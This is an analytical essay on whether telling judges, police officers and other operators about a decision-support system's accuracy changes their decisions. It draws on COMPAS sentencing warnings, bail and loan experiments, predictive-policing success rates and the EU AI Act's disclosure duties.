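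The models in these experiments answered only yes or no, but chatbots also give arguments, which may persuade people whatever accuracy figure they have seen. Feedback also mattered in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, but participants saw no accuracy figure, so the experiment does not show whether one would have made up for missing feedback.

Some operators see outcomes in a way that misleads them about how often the system is right. If an officer spends ten minutes in each flagged box and a burglary is equally likely at any time of day, a visit based on a correct prediction will coincide with the burglary only once in 144 times. If 40% of predictions are right, the officer will come across a burglary on about one visit in 360. An officer who judges the program by these visits will think it is almost always wrong. The officer's presence may also prevent a burglary, which makes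 a useful prediction look like a false alarm.

An accuracy figure announced once in training may not be enough for a police officer who patrols where a program predicts burglaries. In the speed-dating experiments, information about recent cases weakened the effect of the original figure. Seeing hundreds of empty streets could do the same, even though an officer can learn little about the program's accuracy from them. The force could compare every prediction with the burglaries that residents later reported, and give officers the results for their own area over a period long enough to make the figure reliable. Lu and Yin found that people used a summary of this kind without learning which predictions had been right.

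## Why can people take in a low accuracy figure and still decide as before?

An operator can understand an accuracy figure, believe it and still make the same decision as before. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on warnings that a court ordered for judges.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

In 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided whether a judge could consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. According to the opinion, Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and his sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment. He objected that nobody could verify the assessment's accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret.

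The court allowed the scores but limited their use. According to the opinion on FindLaw, judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning to the judge that Northpointe does not reveal how the program weighs its factors, and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The warning must also state that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not intend it for sentencing.

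These are reasons to doubt a score, but none of them is an accuracy figure. The opinion also quotes guidance from the state's corrections department, which expects staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) puts the tool's overall accuracy at slightly more than 65%, but a reader could easily take the guidance to mean that it is right 90% of the time. At that 65% accuracy, staff who overrode the tool in 10 cases out of 100 could correct at most 10 of its roughly 35 mistakes.

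The judge who sentenced Loomis later said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and that the score had only reinforced a conclusion he had reached from the other evidence. If he is right, a warning about the score could not have changed the sentence either.

### Testing the warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's solution on 878 American lay people with jury experience. The participants judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the same title, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend. The warnings did not change bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying who reoffended within two years.

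The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language, and when they also told participants that the machine's predictions had low accuracy. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes made no difference.

People who have already made a decision may be reluctant to revise it, whatever they learn about the advice. The researchers therefore tried a version in which participants saw the machine's prediction before making any decision. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions.

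Giving participants feedback and paying them for correct answers had a small, only weakly significant effect. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice significantly less. But they followed it less when it was closer to the truth, so the strongest warning was counterproductive.

A smaller experiment also tested a warning based on the court's. In it, 225 online workers saw the profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Those who saw only the profiles were right in 54.2% of cases, those who also saw COMPAS scores in 51.0%, and those who saw the scores with the caution about minority offenders in 53.5%. These differences could be due to chance. Participants did not mention the caution when asked how they had used the scores.

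This is weaker evidence that warnings fail. The warning was about fairness to minority offenders and did not include COMPAS's error rate. The study also compared how often participants were right, not how often they followed the score. The warning could have changed many answers without changing average accuracy, if it improved some and made others worse.

### How people used advice that was 68% accurate

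Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told all their participants that a program was right for 68% of defendants. Without a group that did not know the figure, their experiment cannot show what the figure did, but it does show how people treat advice they know is often wrong. (The researchers trained their own program on records from Broward County, Florida, because they could not tell exactly what a COMPAS score represents.)

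In the main study, 103 people, most of whom reported jury experience, predicted whether each of 50 defendants would reoffend within two years. They then saw the program's prediction, with a reminder of its accuracy, and could change their answer.

Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 answers (7.6%). They initially disagreed with the program 1,458 times and switched to its answer in 340 of those cases (23%). Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. The paper's figures imply that the program was right in about 64% of the disagreements, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

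The researchers suggest that participants may have read the low figure as a hint not to take the advice seriously. If so, the figure misled them, because 68% was low only compared with 100%. The researchers also write that the Wisconsin court required judges to receive such information, but the cautions in *Loomis* contain no accuracy rate.

The single figure also concealed a difference between the program's two kinds of prediction. A calculation from the paper's counts suggests that about 75% of its predictions of reoffending were right, compared with 65% of its predictions of no reoffending. (The paper gives two slightly different numbers of defendants whom the program expected to reoffend, and this calculation uses the one that matches 68% accuracy.)

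When participants disagreed with the program, they were, if anything, more open to predictions that a defendant would reoffend, although Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that they were more responsive to predictions that a defendant would not. Of the 390 changes, 260 were towards predicting no reoffending and 130 towards predicting reoffending. But participants had more opportunities to change in the lenient direction, because they had initially disagreed with 1,149 of the program's predictions of no reoffending and 309 of its predictions of reoffending. After the advice, disagreements fell by 18% for predictions of no reoffending and by 26% for predictions of reoffending.

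In further studies, with 20 people in each group, the researchers tried to get participants to use the advice more. Telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended had no detectable effect, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them for agreeing with the program raised the share of answers they changed from about 8% to between 14% and 16%.

### Do people misunderstand percentages?

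People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't have a good sense of what the percentage means. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this with loan decisions in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Their 281 online participants decided whether to approve 10 applications. After each decision, they saw an AI system's advice and could revise their answer.

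One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of the five-day weather forecast or the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine, or to the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on how often participants agreed with the system or switched to its answer. The first two groups were right in 54% and 55% of cases. The group with analogies did significantly worse, at 48%.

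He and colleagues think the analogies may have made participants more aware that the system could be wrong, so relying on it seemed riskier than relying on themselves. One participant, for example, wrote that weather forecasts were usually wrong. But participants who saw analogies did not follow the system significantly less than the others, so it is unclear why these participants made worse decisions.

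Participants who were familiar with the subject of their analogy rated their own understanding of the system higher, but the researchers did not test whether they understood it better. Of the 57 participants who commented unfavourably on the analogies, 14 said that the percentage alone was enough.

Participants' ratings of their own numeracy had no significant relationship with their reliance on the system, which suggests that difficulty with numbers was not the problem. In a second study, 248 people used all three analogies. They knew much less about French trains than about weather forecasts or the vaccine, but relied on the system to a similar extent with each analogy.

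Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain these results. It is still a serious problem with figures that are harder to interpret than "right 75% of the time", such as the detection rate of the imaginary airport scanner, which is easy to mistake for a success rate.

Participants may also have already expected roughly the accuracy they were shown, but He and colleagues did not ask them what they expected. The same may have happened with the stated accuracies of 60% and 70% in the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues.

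### Overrated skill

He and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the system too little because they overestimated their own ability. They refer to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate their skill. Someone who believes they are right 80% of the time has a good reason to keep their own answer when a 75% accurate system disagrees, even if they understand the 75% figure.

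In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice were right only 43% of the time, partly because the researchers had included difficult cases. In the main study, participants averaged 52% even with advice, while the system was right in 7 of the 10 cases. The researchers suggest that participants overrated their own skill, but this is conjecture because they did not ask participants how accurate they thought they were.

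Other experiments support this explanation. Participants in the speed-dating study followed the model more after seeing its record beside their own. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking research overestimated the quality of their own information.

The bail experiment fits this explanation less well. Participants who learned the outcome of every case could have noticed how often they were wrong, but they did not follow the program more. However, they would have had to keep track of their own score and the program's over 50 cases, whereas the speed-dating participants saw both totals on a screen. With only 20 people in a group, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

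Overconfidence in their own skill explains why people don't follow a system more when they learn that it is fairly accurate. It may also indirectly explain why they don't follow it less when they learn that it is inaccurate, because people who mostly trust themselves may hardly be using the advice. In the bail experiment, the program's advice changed 7.6% of answers, so even a warning that made participants ignore it completely would have changed no more than that. If participants in the 2021 experiment gave the machine's predictions as little weight, the effect of a warning would have been hard to detect in their decisions.

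### Anchoring on the score

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust too little. A judge who sees a high risk score and then reads that such scores are unreliable might lower their estimate of the risk slightly but stay close to the score. This would fit Engel and Grgić-Hlača's finding that warnings changed estimates but not decisions.

A second study, which followed the COMPAS disclaimer experiment, tested for anchoring. Participants saw the same 40 defendants, but one group saw each score lowered by up to three points and another saw it raised by up to three. Participants then rated the defendants' risk themselves, and their average rating was 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised ones.

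The scores clearly influenced people's ratings, but this is not necessarily a bias. A risk score is evidence about the defendant, so it is sensible to give a higher rating when the score is higher. Anchoring is easier to establish with a number that carries no information. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled rigged dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average sentence of about eight months, compared with five for those who rolled a low one.

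The second COMPAS study also had no warning, so it does not show whether a score still influences people after they learn that it is unreliable. To test that, researchers would have to raise and lower the scores, both with and without a warning, and see whether the warning reduced the difference between ratings made with raised scores and those made with lowered scores.

In the bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants answered before seeing the program's advice and kept their own answer in about three-quarters of their disagreements with it. This result can still fit the anchoring explanation, because their own first answer may have been the anchor. In the version of the 2021 experiment without a first unaided decision, the warnings still did not change bail decisions. Attachment to a first answer therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though participants may have been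 anchored to the machine's prediction instead.

### A threshold the new estimate does not cross

A warning can change an estimate without changing the decision if the estimate stays on the same side of the threshold for acting. For example, a participant who would refuse bail to anyone with more than a 50% chance of reoffending would still refuse it if a warning lowered the estimate from 75% to 65%.

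This explanation fits the main result of the 2021 experiment, in which estimates changed but decisions did not. However, it cannot easily explain that result on its own, because some estimates should have been close to the threshold. If participants' estimates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the warnings lowered all of them by five points, about 5% of decisions would change. Decisions could have stayed the same overall only if the estimates changed very little or in both directions, or if participants based their decisions on something else.

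People who decided as before may have had good reasons. Green and Chen (2020) argue that better predictions of risk do not necessarily lead to better decisions, because many public decisions must balance reducing risk against other goals. The Wisconsin court makes a similar point about sentencing. A sentence can be meant to punish or deter, as well as to prevent the offender from committing more crimes, and the risk of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves. A judge who learns that a risk score is unreliable may therefore have no reason to change the part of a sentence that is meant as punishment.

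The bail experiment offers some evidence that people adjust their thresholds to the stakes. When participants lost more money for wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend, they made that prediction about 7 percentage points less often, even before seeing the program's advice. When they lost more for failing to predict reoffending, they made the prediction about 11 points more often. Feedback about the outcomes had no detectable effect on their answers.

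But participants did not seem to calculate their thresholds precisely. In two groups, they earned money whenever they agreed with the program, and could gain or lose money by contradicting it. Contradicting it was worthwhile for anyone at least 43% sure of being right in the first group, and at least 86% sure in the second. Participants who calculated these thresholds would have followed the program far more in the second group, but the researchers found no significant difference. Participants may have understood only that they earned money by agreeing with the program.

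How far this applies to judges is also uncertain. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that lay participants in such studies make predictions, not real decisions. A judge deciding on bail also has to consider what detention would do to the defendant and what release might do to someone else. The judge's threshold could therefore be far from 50%, and a warning that had no effect in an experiment might matter to a judge whose estimate was close to that threshold.

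### A warning about the system, not the case

People who read a general warning learn that some of the advice is wrong, but not which advice. A judge who reads that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals still does not know whether the score is wrong for the person in court. With no reason to doubt that score, the judge may accept the warning and decide as before.

Participants did not improve when they were also told about the machine's low accuracy, which supports this explanation. The counterproductive effect of the graphical warnings partly supports it too. The warnings made people follow the advice less without helping them recognise when it was wrong.

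A general loss of trust can do harm even if it affects good and bad advice equally. In the bail experiment, the program was right in about 64 of every 100 disagreements. If participants switched to the program's answer in 23 of them, chosen at random, about 15 switches would be to a correct answer and 8 to a wrong one. A warning that halved the switches would then prevent about four mistakes but lose about seven correct answers. This may partly explain why the graphical warnings were counterproductive, although Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the effect was not even, because participants became less likely to follow the advice specifically when it was closer to the truth.

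People can identify some doubtful cases without a warning. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants departed from the program's predictions more often when a defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of the scale, where the prediction was least certain. Participants did not see the score, so they were presumably responding to conflicting facts in those cases. A general warning to be careful would add little to what they could already see.

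More specific accuracy figures might help. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest testing separate accuracy rates for different types of crime or defendant, like the separate success rates for residential streets and the railway station in the hot-spot example.

In a separate opinion agreeing with the outcome in *Loomis*, one justice would have required sentencing judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS and its relevance to the individual sentence. The justice wrote that the court itself had not understood the program well and had received few answers to its repeated questions about how it worked. A judge can read a standard warning without applying it to the defendant, but would find it harder to give such an explanation without doing so. None of the experiments described here asked participants for an explanation of this kind.

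## What is known about police officers and the success rates of predicted hot spots?

A police force that wants to tell its officers how often predicted hot spots are right has to decide what to count. Suppose that 10 of 100 flagged boxes had a recorded crime, 5 had an arrest, and 2 of the 5 arrests were lawful. The force could announce a "40% legitimate-arrest rate", and officers could reasonably think that 40 of every 100 flagged boxes lead to a lawful arrest, when only 2 did.

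| What the force counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged boxes with a recorded crime | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Flagged boxes with an arrest | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Flagged boxes with an arrest that held up | 2 / 100 | 2% |
| Arrests that held up | 2 / 5 | 40% |

If the program forecasts crimes, its success rate is 10%. The 40% depends as much on the officers as on the forecasts, because officers decide whom to arrest. If they had let two of the weaker cases go, the rate would have been 67% (2 of 3), with the same boxes and crimes. Five arrests are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since 2 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval).

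The force would also have to define "legitimate". In the United States, police may arrest someone if they have probable cause to believe the person committed a crime. An arrest can meet that standard even if prosecutors later drop the case, so a rate that counts only arrests leading to conviction will usually be lower than one that counts all lawful arrests.

### How patrols distort the record

Even the 10% is hard to interpret, because patrols affect both what happens in the boxes and what the police find out about it. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged boxes would have a burglary if officers stayed away, and that patrols prevent 10 of those burglaries. The force will record a success rate of 30% rather than 40%, because the boxes where patrols prevented a burglary will count as wrong forecasts.

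It is uncertain how much patrols deter. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, a study for London's Metropolitan Police, call the evidence on visible patrols inconsistent. They cite an analysis of three London boroughs that found a slight fall in crime, which could have been due to chance. In Los Angeles, an average amount of patrolling in computer-selected boxes went with a 7.4% drop in crime, according to Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such forecasts.)

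Patrols can also raise the recorded success rate. An officer who finds drugs on someone in a flagged box records a crime that nobody would otherwise have reported. If the force counts any recorded crime as a success, the forecast is then counted as correct because the officer was there.

The distortion can grow if the program learns from such records. The Los Angeles forecasts used this formula for the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t*:

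$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega\,(t - t_n^i)}.$$

The first term, *μ*, is the box's usual rate. Each earlier crime in the box, at time *tᵢ*, adds a boost that starts at *θω* and fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula treats every recorded event alike, whether a victim reported it or a patrol discovered it.

Two boxes might each have one drug offence a day, which the police record only if an officer is present. If the first patrol happens to go to box A and makes an arrest, the forecast for A rises above the forecast for B, so the next patrol also goes to A and makes another arrest. After ten days, the police have made ten arrests in A and none in B. Every forecast for A has proved right, but forecasts for B would have been right just as often if the patrols had gone there.

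Lum and Isaac simulated this kind of feedback with drug arrests in Oakland, California. Brantingham and colleagues accept that it can happen, but point out that most predictive policing programs forecast burglaries, robberies and other crimes that the public reports. Police then return to places where people have called them. This weakens the feedback but doesn't necessarily remove it, since people may report more crimes when officers are nearby.

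One remedy is to count only the flagged boxes that nobody patrolled, but this is fair only if officers do not choose the riskiest boxes to patrol. Officers in London patrolled predicted areas more often and for longer when they already considered them hot spots. Leaving out the patrolled boxes there would have removed some of the best predictions. A force could avoid this problem by randomly choosing some flagged boxes to leave without extra patrols and measuring the success rate in those.

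### Measured success rates

In 2023, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested predictions that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. The company had made 23,760 of them between February and December 2018. Plainfield was a good place to test them because its police had rarely, if ever, used them to direct patrols. Officers had visited the predicted box at the predicted time in only 129 cases, apparently by coincidence, and the journalists excluded these. They counted a prediction as right if police records showed a crime of the predicted type in the box during the predicted shift, which lasted almost 12 hours.

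The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own program to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Their maps showed squares with a 40% to 60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. Before a trial in 2012, they checked the program against crimes from the second half of 2011. RAND, an American research organisation, published the results in its evaluation of the trial.

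| Forecast | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plainfield, burglary | A burglary in the box during the shift | 0.1% |
| Plainfield, robbery or aggravated assault | Either crime in the box during the shift | 0.6% |
| Plainfield, all predictions | Any reported crime | 18% |
| Shreveport, orange and red squares | A property crime in the square during the month | 20% |
| Shreveport, red squares | A property crime in the square during the month | 25% |
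| Shreveport, red squares and surroundings | A property crime in the square or within 400 feet during the month | 68% |

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. In Plainfield, any reported crime counted, so a fraud or a case of marijuana possession could make a robbery forecast correct. In Shreveport, the 68% rate includes crimes within 400 feet of a red square, which makes the area about eight times as large. That rate is close to the program's estimate of more than 60%, but the estimate was for the square alone, where the observed rate was 25%. An officer who took the colours at face value would have expected crime in red squares far more often than it occurred.

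A success rate also depends on the length of the forecast. A 25% chance of a crime over a month is only about 1% a day, if every day is equally risky. A sergeant who told officers that red squares are "right 25% of the time" without mentioning the month would badly mislead them about a single shift.

The Markup concluded that the Plainfield forecasts were only slightly better than picking places at random. A rough calculation supports this for burglary but not for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 boxes of the size the journalists used. If its 139 robberies and aggravated assaults had been spread evenly over those boxes and over two 12-hour shifts a day, a randomly chosen box would have had about a 0.05% chance of one occurring there during a shift. The forecasts' success rate for these crimes was 0.6%, roughly 11 times as high. For burglary, the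 forecasts did about twice as well as chance.

A success rate 11 times the average may still not be useful, because an officer would have had to cover about 180 predicted boxes for each one with a robbery or assault, and officers who know the town could probably also beat a random choice. The true rate is somewhat higher because some crimes go unreported. The journalists cite a government report that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. If unreported crimes were as likely as reported ones to fall inside the predicted boxes, the success rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

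### Rates that look like success rates

The "hit rates" in the London evaluation are detection rates. Bryant and colleagues tested four forecasting products in Reading and Slough, two towns west of London, because patrols in London were already following forecasts. For each eight-hour shift, the products marked a small area as likely to have a particular type of crime. Over 12 weeks in early 2015, the marked areas contained between 8.7% and 17.7% of the crimes in Reading and between 4.0% and 10.1% of those in Slough.

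The success rates were much lower. Each product marked an average of 5 to 14 boxes per shift for each of four types of crime, or at least 5,000 forecasts per town. In Reading, about 52 of 293 crimes happened in the boxes marked by the best product, so at most around 1% of its forecasts were right. Yet crime was 11 to 23 times as dense in the boxes as in the town as a whole. As in Plainfield, the success rate was low mainly because a given type of crime very rarely happens in a small box during one shift.

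Amsterdam's police reported that their program predicted about 41% of muggings, according to unpublished results that Bryant and colleagues cite. This is also a detection rate. In Shreveport, the two kinds of rate happened to be equal. Red squares contained 25% of all property crimes, and 25% of red squares had a property crime in a given month, so "25% accurate" could have meant either.

In Plainfield, the forecasts covered 34 of 336 crimes of the predicted types, or 10%. The Markup also calls this a "success rate", but considers it less useful for judging the software. A police force could accurately quote either the 10% or the 0.1% for burglaries.

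The Los Angeles researchers measured arrests. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests in the boxes on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests equaled 5.6% to 10.7% of reported crimes in the algorithm's boxes and 7.0% to 14.9% in the analysts'.

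These percentages do not show how many boxes had a crime. They also cannot be used to calculate a rate of legitimate arrests, because the researchers included arrests for every kind of offence and did not check whether prosecutors brought charges. They do show why a raw count of arrests is a poor measure of a forecast, since the number of arrests doubled but arrests per reported crime did not rise.

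Even a well-defined success rate depends on knowing when and where crimes happened. People who come home to a burgled house often cannot say when the burglar was there. In the London evaluation, only 45% of burglaries and 36% of thefts from vehicles could be placed entirely within one shift. The researchers assigned each crime to the middle of the period in which it could have happened, so a forecast could be counted as right or wrong because of a guess. Recorded locations can also be wrong. Bryant and colleagues cite research on robberies in which the average error was 193 metres, more than the width of the smaller boxes in their trial.

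None of these studies found a 40% success rate for a specific crime in a small box on a single shift. To reach 40%, a program would probably need a longer period, a larger area or a looser definition of success.

### Gunshot detectors and face recognition

Police also respond to real-time alerts from gunshot detectors, which use microphones to locate possible shots. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) examined about 50,000 alerts and found that officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. The New York City Comptroller (2024) reported that in June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed shootings in 13% of cases. They judged 5% to be unfounded and could not tell what happened in the other 82%.

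An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real gunshot, because someone can fire a gun, hit nothing and leave before officers arrive. The true success rate in New York that month could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 95%. But for an officer who wants to know how likely a visit is to turn up evidence, 13% is the relevant figure.

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. When Fussey and Murray (2019) observed trials by the Metropolitan Police, they could verify only 8 of 42 matches as correct, or 19%. The force itself reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces, a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003%. That rate would be tiny even for a mediocre system, because almost nobody who walks past is on the list. The share of alerts that were false is more informative, and it was at most about 1% if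 each arrest followed a correct alert.

Officers can usually check a face-recognition alert by comparing the pictures and asking the person's name. An officer in a predicted hot spot has no similar way to check the prediction, because a burglary could still happen at eleven o'clock on a street that was empty at ten.

### What officers make of forecasts

None of the studies described here gave officers a success rate and measured what they did next. The Shreveport trial came close, because its officers worked from maps based on estimated probabilities, but the sample maps that RAND reproduces label the colours "medium to high" and "high", without percentages. Every district that used forecasts had the same kind of map, so the trial cannot show whether the risk levels changed officers' behaviour.

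Officers who rode with the researchers looked at new maps and said they already knew where the hot spots were. The forecasts hardly changed from month to month. Crime did not fall significantly more in the three districts with forecasts than in three comparable districts where officers responded to recent clusters of crime, but with so few districts, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

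London officers had similar complaints. In surveys by master's students in 2014, between a third and two-thirds of officers were sceptical of the forecasts. The sceptics tended to be lower in rank but longer-serving. They said the boxes either covered places they already knew about or sent them to unfamiliar places where they encountered little crime. In an online survey of roughly 100 people the following year, about 56% thought the forecasts were inaccurate or no more accurate than earlier methods, and only 23% used the maps every shift. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical.

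The officers had no success rate for the forecasts, and their brief visits to the boxes were a poor way to judge it. Some were frustrated that they could not report back on whether forecasts had been right. But the officers were right that most forecasts fail. If the success rates in London resembled those in Reading and Slough, a truthful figure would have confirmed their doubts.

Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, describe in more detail how such doubts form. Researchers joined Philadelphia officers for about 100 shifts during a 2015–2016 experiment in which a program marked three 500-foot squares for each police district and shift. Two officers complained that the program had sent them to roughly the same place for three nights and no violent crime had happened there. They also said it had missed a recent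 homicide by one block and had not moved the square afterwards.

Three quiet nights are almost no evidence against a forecast. If the chance of a violent crime in the square was 1% a night, three nights in a row would pass without one 97% of the time. Even if the chance was 40% a night, this would happen 22% of the time. Bryant and colleagues warn that people judge forecasts by the first few successes and failures, and recommend explaining to officers that a forecast is a probability, as in weather forecasting. Showing officers a success rate could help them know how many quiet nights to expect.

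Apart from inaccuracy, some Philadelphia officers raised objections that a success rate would not settle. They thought that no computer could predict human behaviour, or resented having to stay in a square while colleagues answered urgent calls. Their department accepted ordinary crime maps, which use the same data to show where crimes have already happened. Officers might therefore accept a success rate more readily as part of a record of past crimes than as a claim about the future, though the researchers did not test this.

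Other officers found the squares useful in ways that did not depend on the forecast being right. One officer with years of experience in her district discovered streets she had never patrolled, and several said they had more time to talk to residents.

### Following advice that matches one's own judgment

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just Like I Thought"*, tested how Dutch police officers respond to recommendations from a realistic mock forecasting system. They varied whether the recommendation matched the officers' intuitive judgment and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgment. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

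This fits the reactions in Philadelphia, where officers thought squares near busy shopping streets made more sense than one in a quiet corner. It also limits what a forecasting program can add, because officers who follow only the forecasts they agree with will mostly go where they would have gone anyway. They may catch some of the program's mistakes, but they will also reject correct forecasts about places they have overlooked.

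The experiment did not include a success rate, and seeing one might have made the officers rely less on their own judgment. In the speed-dating experiments by Lu and Yin, online workers judged a model by how often it agreed with them until they learned how often it had been right. Police officers may be harder to persuade, because they have years of experience with the places on the map, while the online workers had none with the daters. Separate success rates for forecasts that officers expected and forecasts that surprised them might be more persuasive than one overall rate. If the surprising forecasts proved right as often as the expected ones, officers would have a reason to follow them.

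### Could a low figure restrain stops and searches?

One argument for disclosing a low success rate is that officers who know most forecasts fail will be slower to treat people in a flagged box as suspects. A success rate that justifies a brief patrol can be far too low to justify a search, and it applies to the place, not to any person in it. Brantingham and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson's concern that officers who know they are in a predicted area may become more alert in ways that amplify bias. A member of a minority group could then face police action there that they would not face elsewhere.

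Expectations can strongly affect officers, as research on dispatch information shows. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, Paul Taylor put 306 officers through a simulated call about a possible trespasser, who pulled out a mobile phone. Of the officers told beforehand that the man seemed to be holding a gun, 62% shot him, compared with 28% of those who received no such update and 6% of those told that he seemed to be talking on a phone.

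The experiment makes it plausible that what officers hear before they arrive affects how they interpret an ambiguous movement. But a coloured box on a map is a much weaker cue than a report of a gun, and shooting is a very different decision from stopping someone. The experiment also does not show that a warning would undo the effect. To test that, researchers would have to tell some officers that such reports are often wrong and see whether fewer of them shot.

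Chicago's Inspector General found, in a report on gunshot detection, that some officers on patrol had cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down a person. These officers were treating the number of alerts as evidence about the people nearby. If they had known that only about 9% of alerts led to evidence of a gun crime, they would have had less reason to do so, and a supervisor or judge could have challenged the stops more easily.

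There is also some evidence that officers respond to how a force measures success. In two of the Shreveport districts, officers said the aim had changed from many arrests to "quality arrests", meaning arrests for serious crimes or of people with serious criminal histories. A legitimate-arrest rate might similarly discourage weak arrests. But the same officers looked for people committing minor violations, such as walking in the road where there was a pavement, and ran their names through police databases. They arrested some and let others go with a warning while asking what they knew about local crime. Most of these encounters would not count towards an arrest target.

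In the third Shreveport district, officers with the same kind of map concentrated on truancy and drugs. In July 2012, officers across all three districts filled in 274 cards about people they questioned. In December they filled in only 33, largely because they spent far fewer hours on the project. Police commanders and staffing had at least as much effect as the forecasts on who was stopped.

Low success rates did not prevent minor police encounters in Philadelphia either. In squares where the predicted violence almost never happened, officers on patrol recorded the identity card of a woman begging outside a shop and told her to move on. On another street, they sent children indoors because of a curfew. Neither action depended on the forecast being right, so a lower success rate would have given the officers no reason to act differently. A lower rate could still restrain an officer who cites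 the forecast to justify a search.

### Could it make officers ignore the forecasts?

The opposite concern is that officers will stop visiting the boxes if they are told a low figure. Many officers in London and Philadelphia already doubted the forecasts, and they could take a success rate of 1% as official confirmation of their doubts. However, students in experiments by Manzey and colleagues rarely ignored alarms that they could check, and patrolling a box is partly a way of checking the forecast.

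Officers may use forecasts less for reasons other than distrust. In London, the decline may have followed changes in leadership that made officers think priorities had changed, and many officers said they lacked the staff to patrol the boxes properly. In Shreveport, the hours that officers spent on forecast patrols fell by more than 60% during the trial. Illness, holidays and better overtime work elsewhere contributed, as did a summer shortage of air-conditioned cars in one district. A force that announced a success rate during such a decline could wrongly blame the figure for it.

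The effect of showing officers the success rate would depend on what they had expected and on how the force presented the figure. In Plainfield, officers could have heard that 99.4% of robbery and assault forecasts were wrong or, for the same forecasts, that the predicted boxes had about 11 times the average risk.

Both expectations could be right. Some officers might stop going to flagged boxes while others kept going but searched fewer people there. Searches would fall in either case, so a force could not tell from the total whether officers had become more careful or had merely stayed away. It would also have to record how long officers spent in the boxes, how many people they stopped and searched per hour, and how often a search found evidence.

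A force could test this by adapting the Los Angeles experiment, in which police randomly varied the map officers received each day. It could randomly assign two versions of one map, with the success rate and average risk printed on only one. Assigning each district or team to a single version would work better than changing it daily, because officers would remember the figure on days when they did not see it. Detecting a modest change in searches would take many more districts than the six in Shreveport.

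## What must professionals be told about accuracy, and what happens when they are told?

Police forces, hospitals and airports often buy decision-support systems from suppliers. Before an operator can use an accuracy figure, the supplier has to measure and disclose it, the buyer has to pass it on, and the operator has to notice it. The law mostly deals with the supplier. From December 2027, suppliers of many high-stakes systems in the European Union will have to declare accuracy figures. In the United States, a similar rule for medical software ends on 28 December 2026.

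### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, calls the supplier the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are part of regulated products such as medical devices, and others are stand-alone systems for purposes the Act lists, such as assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime.

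Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The supplier must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the accuracy buyers can expect, any known circumstances that might affect it and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

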